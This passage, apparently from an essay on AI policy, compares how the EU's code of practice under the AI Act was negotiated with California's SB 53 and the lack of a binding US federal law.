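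The EU's code is the best evidence for his view. Experts and officials negotiated it in working groups that few voters followed, and it includes the kind of outside evaluation that California dropped from SB 53. However, the AI Act already required developers to manage these risks, and legislators had agreed on that requirement after ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue. The negotiators in Brussels were arguing over how to carry out a binding law, and Congress has not yet passed one.
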